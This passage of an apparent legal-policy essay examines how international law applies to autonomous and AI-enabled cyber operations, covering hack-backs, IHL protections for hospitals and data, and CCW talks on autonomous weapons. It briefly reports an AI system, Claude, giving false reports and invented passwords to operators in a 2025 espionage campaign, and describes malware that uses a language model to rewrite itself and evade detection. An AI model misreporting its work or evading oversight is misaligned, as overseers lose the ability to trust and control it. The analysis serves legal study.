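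If patients died, the victim state might call the operation a use of force. Australia's test in the United Nations compendium covers consequences that the attacker intended or could reasonably have expected, so the victim state could argue foreseeability without proving intent. Marques argues that international law in general is shifting from intent to foreseeability, and that AI reinforces the trend because nobody can reliably reconstruct why a system acted as it did. If a state releases an agent without adequate testing, safeguards or supervision, he would treat harm from its predictable behaviour as foreseeable.

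That approach seems sensible, but it leaves open what the state must have foreseen. A state can easily foresee that an agent may stray, but can much less easily foresee that it will end up in a particular hospital. If foreseeing the general risk is enough, a state will be responsible for nearly anything its agents do, but if it must have foreseen the specific harm, it will almost always have an excuse. That excuse gets weaker with each published incident, and after the Hugging Face break-in no government can plausibly claim that it did not know agents might leave their assigned targets. Haataja thought that states generally know the expected effects of offensive operations in advance, and so can design their tools to be lawful. This is more convincing for a tool that follows a fixed plan than for an agent that picks its own route.

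Human approval does not solve the problem either. The operators in the 2025 campaign spent minutes reviewing work that had taken Claude hours, and they relied on Claude's reports, some of which were false. An operator might approve the next step without learning that the target network belonged to a hospital. Schmitt records a debate over whether an honest and reasonable mistake of fact excuses a state. He thinks it should not, unless the rule in question requires intent, because otherwise the victim would bear the consequences of the mistake.

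### Striking back automatically

The hospital's government might want to stop the agent immediately and, given the agent's speed, might let software make the decision. Defending only inside the hospital's own network raises few legal problems. A hack-back, which disables machines in another country, may violate that country's sovereignty, so it needs a justification.

The usual legal basis for a response is the law of countermeasures. The target must be a state that has committed a wrongful act, and the response must be proportionate and aim to stop the wrong or obtain reparation. Before acting, the victim state is also supposed to call on the other state to stop and notify it of the planned response. An automatic system can hardly do that, but Schmitt finds that the states that have addressed this, including France, the Netherlands, the UK and the United States, reject a strict duty of notice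 where it would defeat the purpose of the countermeasure or reveal sensitive capabilities.

The greater danger is hitting the wrong country. Software that traces an intrusion to a hijacked machine in a third state may disable computers belonging to a government that had nothing to do with the intrusion. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the standard articles on state responsibility, warned that a state taking countermeasures "acts at its peril". Most of the second Tallinn Manual's experts agreed, although some would have excused an honest and reasonable mistake. On the majority's view, the hospital's government would have broken the law, and the innocent state could take countermeasures against it. If that state also used automated defences, the two could disable each other's systems several times before an official on either side had read a report.

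Haataja regards hack-backs as the hardest use of autonomy for this reason. The software would have to make complicated judgements of law and fact, partly from non-technical information, and errors could escalate a conflict. Claude's invented passwords mostly wasted its operators' time, but a similar error about who was behind an attack could put the defending state in breach of international law.

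A victim state could also justify its response by pleading necessity, which does not require it to know who is responsible for the attack. The plea is available only if the response is the sole way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril, and does not seriously impair an essential interest of the state it affects. An attack that is shutting down a hospital might qualify. But before disabling a foreign server in response, an AI system would also have to establish that the server was not supporting another hospital.

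### Agreement that the law applies, but not on how

The espionage campaign supports the main objection to relying on existing law, which is that states disagree about what that law forbids. African Union members would consider the campaign a clear violation, while some European governments would probably call it lawful. The EU treats the number of states with published views as a sign that the law is fit for purpose, but that number includes both groups, so it shows participation in the debate rather than agreement.

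Defenders of existing law reply that national positions are narrowing the gap. Thailand published its position in July 2025, joining 31 other states, according to UNIDIR's *Further building common understandings on international law and cyberspace*. New Zealand and South Korea also published positions before the OEWG's last session. CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* notes that all three governments gave detailed views on sovereignty, due diligence and the use of force. Australia adds that positions make states more predictable even where they differ, because each state knows what the others will treat as a violation.

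This argument has some merit, but progress is slow. It took more than a year to go from 32 positions to 37, and the UN has 193 members. Scottish Legal News' *States urged to clarify legal weight of cyber positions* reports on a study by Kubo Mačák of the University of Exeter, who spoke to representatives of almost 50 countries. Most of the 37 states are in the global north, and the legal weight of their statements remains uncertain. Mačák suggests that governments state what legal significance they intend their positions to have, and that the International Law Commission or an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice could also help. More positions will not by themselves bring agreement. The African Union's common position made the disagreement over sovereignty clearer and arguably wider.

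Still, governments could clarify much of the hospital case without negotiating anything. Each could state in its national position whether an unintended shutdown of essential services can be a prohibited intervention, and whether it accepts responsibility when an agent it launched goes beyond its assigned targets. The EU wants the thematic groups to work through real-world scenarios, and the hospital case would be a good first one.

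## Limits in armed conflict and the debate on autonomous weapons

If the two states in the hospital case had been at war, the victim would have had a clearer rule to rely on. Parties to an armed conflict must respect and protect medical services, whether or not anyone meant to coerce a government. IHL begins to apply when states use armed force against each other, or when fighting involving an organised armed group becomes sustained. It then covers cyber operations linked to the conflict, including those by civilian hackers. Lawyers disagree about whether a cyber operation can start an armed conflict by itself, but in most wartime cases conventional fighting is already under way, so the question does not need to be settled.

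### What IHL requires of an attacker

Under the principle of distinction, a party may attack only fighters, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Military objectives are objects that contribute to military action and whose loss would give the attacker a definite advantage. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. Attackers must also take precautions by doing what is feasible to check the target and minimize civilian harm. Most of the detailed rules cover only "attacks", and states disagree about what counts as an attack in cyberspace.

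The law also applies before any fighting starts. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Each state reviews its own weapons, and its conclusion does not bind other states. The United States is not a party but conducts reviews as a matter of policy. According to the Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), a report on a panel of experts, this policy covers cyber weapons, but the Pentagon's manual states that not every cyber capability is a weapon. A tool that the Pentagon classes as something else may escape the same scrutiny. *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain* (Yang, 2025) notes that even for physical autonomous weapons, lawyers still debate whether a review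 must cover the software, its training data and later versions.

### An autonomous tool in a shared data centre

Suppose an army sends an autonomous tool to disable an enemy headquarters network. The network runs on servers in a commercial data centre, which also hosts a hospital's patient records and a payments service.

The headquarters network is a military objective. The data centre starts out as civilian property. Wen Zhou, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), writes that not every military use removes that civilian status. The headquarters' use of the data centre may have made some of the servers lawful targets without changing the status of the rest.

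The commander then has to consider who else depends on the equipment. The ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026), a working paper from July, holds that attackers must assess all reasonably foreseeable effects on civilians, including indirect ones. If the tool overloads storage that the hospital shares, and patients go without treatment because doctors cannot open their records, that harm counts even though the tool never entered the hospital's own system. Feasible precautions might include mapping the shared equipment, testing the tool on a replica, confining it to listed machines, giving it an expiry time and keeping a way to stop it. The defending state has responsibilities too. The ICRC wants armed forces to separate military systems from civilian ones where they can, which would have avoided much of the problem here.

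IHL judges commanders by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available, even if that conclusion proves wrong. According to the Lieber Institute, participants in the November 2025 workshop thought the speed of AI affects this standard in two ways. When there is less time, fewer precautions are feasible, so it may sometimes be reasonable to act on an AI system's output without checking it. But people skip checks because they have got used to trusting the machine, too. It would also be odd if commanders could escape a duty by choosing a tool that leaves them no time to perform it.

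The analysis gets harder if the tool rewrites its own code. The workshop discussed malware that uses a language model to change itself, both to exploit a target's weaknesses and to avoid detection. Changes that only disguise the code make little legal difference. But if a change gives the tool a new way to spread, it could reach the hospital's records, which would invalidate the commander's estimate of civilian harm. The lawyers who reviewed the tool would also have approved only the earlier version.

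IHL prohibits attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. A commander who cannot say where a cyber tool might go should therefore not launch it, or should first set limits that it cannot rewrite. The law does not specify how much uncertainty is too much. Members of the Lieber Institute's panel thought commanders must watch for signs that a system is behaving in unintended ways and decide in real time whether its use is still lawful. That rule is sensible for a drone with a video link, but it is harder to apply to a tool hidden inside an enemy network, which may send nothing back because any signal could reveal it.

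If civilians die, the state remains responsible for a violation, but convicting an individual would be difficult. Yang points out that war crimes require a guilty state of mind, which is hard to establish when the system made the choice. Commanders can be liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about, but a program is not a subordinate in the ordinary sense.

### The ICRC's position

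The ICRC's working paper supports part of each camp's position in the treaty debate. The ICRC insists that existing IHL binds all cyber operations in armed conflict, including those that use AI. It also asks states to consider whether that law protects people well enough from increasingly autonomous capabilities, or "whether additional limits are needed". It worries about indiscriminate attacks, damage to civilian infrastructure and uncontrolled escalation, and about AI tools with weak safeguards reaching people who do not know or care about IHL.

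A government that thinks the law is sufficient can quote the first half of this, and a supporter of a treaty can quote the second, but neither should claim the ICRC's support. The ICRC has not said that the law on cyber operations falls short, and its question concerns harm to civilians in war, which is much narrower than Russia's convention concept. The ICRC's *OEWG* statement, delivered at that group's last session, left open whether states should develop shared interpretations or negotiate a binding instrument, but insisted that neither process cast doubt on the protection civilians already have.

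The ICRC's *Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026), a statement to the July plenary, repeated the organisation's question about autonomous capabilities. It also urged states to concentrate on operations that cause no physical damage, and to start from a resolution adopted in October 2024 by the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, in which all states take part. Rodenhauser, who works for the ICRC, writes in *The ICT resolution of the 34th International Conference* that the resolution was the first multilateral text in which states committed to protecting civilians in armed conflict against the risks of malicious ICT activities. It also confirms that parties must respect medical facilities and humanitarian work online. It does not settle how the rules apply to disabled systems or deleted data, and Rodenhauser calls it only a first step.

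More detail should come from the Global IHL Initiative, which six states and the ICRC launched in September 2024 to strengthen political support for IHL. Ghana, Luxembourg, Mexico, Switzerland and the ICRC lead its work on ICTs. On 1 April 2026, they published a first draft of their conclusions. Zhou wrote that they aimed to finish by the end of the year, and in July the ICRC still described the document as forthcoming.

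Some governments remain wary of applying IHL to cyber operations. In July, Cuba objected to applying it "automatically", continuing an argument that contributed to the failure of the 2016–2017 GGE, when Cuba said that recognising IHL in this field would legitimise war in cyberspace. China has urged caution on similar grounds. The ICRC replied in its July statement that nothing in IHL authorises aggression or any other use of force that the UN Charter forbids. This is hard to dispute legally, since rules on the treatment of prisoners, for example, do not permit anyone to start a war. The worry is political, because governments that talk about lawful cyberattacks may come to see them as normal. China has still engaged with the subject, and was one of the six states that launched the Global IHL Initiative.

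### Attacks, data and civilian engineers

In the data-centre example, much depends on whether disabling a network is an "attack". Most of the second Tallinn Manual's experts thought that a loss of function counts as damage only if restoring it requires replacing physical components. Under the Pentagon's manual, the question is whether the effects would amount to a use of force if caused by physical means. If the tool locks the headquarters' files and technicians can restore them from backups, the operation may not be an attack under either test. The army would then have no duty to weigh the payments service's week offline against the military gain, although it would still have to respect medical services and take constant care to spare civilians.

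The ICRC considers that result too narrow. Zhou warns that restrictive readings of "attack" are hard to reconcile with the purpose of IHL, because disabling a power grid or a hospital network can hurt people without physically damaging anything. A high threshold gives states more room for operations that are less destructive than bombing, which has some humanitarian merit. AI weakens this argument, however, because operations below the threshold caused fairly little harm when a skilled team needed months to disable one network, but an autonomous tool could disable hundreds.

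Data raises a similar difficulty because IHL protects civilian "objects", and most of the Tallinn experts thought that data is too intangible to be one. On that view, an army could erase a country's land registry without attacking a civilian object. Zhou argues that excluding civilian data from this protection would risk a significant gap, since more and more essential data is digital rather than physical. There is wider agreement that the special protection of hospitals extends to their data.

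The workshop participants discussed two compromises. The first would protect only essential data. The Lieber Institute's account criticises this as impractical, partly because nobody could say when data stops being essential. The second would separate "process data", such as an AI model, from "content data", such as the model's training data. This distinction looks weak for AI, because an attacker can sabotage a model by corrupting a small part of its training data. If a hospital relied on the model, patients would suffer the same harm whichever kind of data the attacker had altered.

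People, like objects, can lose protection from attack. Civilians are protected "unless and for such time as" they take a direct part in hostilities. Under ICRC guidance, an act qualifies if it is likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, causes that harm directly, and aims to help the other side. AI models need regular maintenance, and companies often send engineers to work alongside the troops who use the models.

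Some of the workshop's experts thought these engineers lose protection only while they are modifying, retraining or updating the system. Others thought they lose it for as long as they are available to do this work, which could be the whole length of a contract. The shorter period fits the treaty's wording better, since being on call is not the same as taking part. The longer one could make an engineer a lawful target while asleep at home. Most participants agreed that developers stop participating once they no longer control or oversee the tool, unless others can reasonably expect them to participate again. Most also thought location makes no legal difference. An engineer who runs an operation from a neutral country could therefore lose protection, although a strike there would raise serious sovereignty problems.

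### Could software be a lethal autonomous weapon?

States have been discussing rules for autonomous weapons under the CCW, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The talks take place in the GGE on LAWS, an expert group separate from the GGEs on ICT security. Its December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapons system as at least one weapon working together with "technological components", so that the whole can find, choose and attack a target with no human operator stepping in at any of those stages. The group revised this wording before adopting its report on 4 September 2026. Shortly before the adoption, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, recorded how the group understood the new version.

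"Weapon" is the hardest element for software to meet. The draft does not define the word, and its phrasing fits a missile and its guidance computer better than malware, where the same code would have to be both the weapon and the technological component. Still, code can have the effects of a weapon. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, describe Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 in an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, as arguably the first highly autonomous weapon, depending on how one defines a weapon. A program that only copies files is unlikely to qualify.

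Software meets the "target" element more easily, because it can find a server, choose it and attack it. Under the December draft, a system can qualify even if a person sets the parameters of the target. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair distinguished between a specific group of targets that the attackers have picked and a category within which the system picks. A system that picks within a category remains covered. The army in the data-centre example could argue that its tool falls outside the definition because the commander chose the network. That argument would not work for a tool programmed to disable air-defence computers wherever it finds them.

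Despite the name, the draft does not exclude a system merely because it can be used without killing, for instance to damage objects. Malware that wrecks a turbine could therefore qualify, but it is more doubtful that malware that freezes computers or erases records would, for much the same reasons that states disagree about attacks and data.

Stuxnet needed human help to get into the plant but no instructions after that, while the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign approved certain steps. On the chair's reading, such approval would not by itself put a system outside the definition, because "what matters is what a system is capable of doing". The purpose it was designed for is also irrelevant.

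A destructive and highly autonomous cyber tool could therefore fit the words, but states probably did not mean to include one. Liivoja and Väljataga found that the CCW group had "studiously avoided" the idea of an autonomous cyber weapon and had mentioned cyber matters mainly as a threat to physical weapons, such as through hacking. The drafters of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also set cyber capabilities aside, because time was short and the subject was already complicated. Yang treats autonomous weapons and AI-run cyber operations as separate topics for separate UN forums. The December draft does not mention cyber operations, and the ICRC put its question about autonomous ICT capabilities to the Global Mechanism. A government that wanted to include cyber tools would probably have to say so explicitly and persuade the others.

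### What the CCW parties decided in 2026

The expert group's report contains agreed elements of a possible instrument but leaves open whether it should be binding. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, the group recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide how to continue. Austria wanted them to become the basis for negotiating a protocol, and complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. China supported the "continuous development of rules" within the convention, without committing to a treaty. Türkiye had already stated for the record that the elements create no new legal obligations.

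The Review Conference met in Geneva in November. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. They did agree to keep talking, but according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from arms producers such as the United States and Russia weakened the agreement, which leaves open whether any future measures will be binding.

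### If the CCW leaves cyber tools out

IHL would still govern the use of AI-enabled cyber tools in armed conflict. The December draft prohibits the use of systems whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) links this rule to the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. A commander who launches malware must obey that ban whatever the CCW parties decide.

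The more specific safeguards in the December draft would not apply to cyber tools. Under the draft, states should limit an autonomous weapon's types of target, area, duration and number of engagements, and make sure people can deactivate it in time. They should also prevent it from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, and review modifications that affect how it selects targets. These measures would suit self-rewriting malware well. Leaving cyber tools out matters little now because the measures are not binding, but it would matter more if they became a treaty.

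The ICRC wants such a treaty to go beyond existing IHL. In its August paper, it proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. An equivalent rule for cyber tools would change the answer in the data-centre example. However carefully the staff had estimated the civilian harm, the commander could not send an autonomous tool against a commercial data centre, because only the army's use of it could make it a military objective.

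The UN General Assembly offers a way around the argument over what counts as a weapon. Its 2024 resolution on AI in the military domain (79/239) affirms that international law applies to military AI from research through to use. The Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025) notes that the wider international debate now extends to cyber operations and software that helps commanders make decisions. The Assembly can act by majority vote, whereas a single government can block the CCW. But its resolutions do not bind states, and a majority that leaves out the leading military powers would have limited influence on how those powers build their tools. Russia told the CCW's preparatory meeting that moving discussion of autonomous weapons to any other forum would be counterproductive, and it could easily make the same objection to a proposal on autonomous cyber tools.
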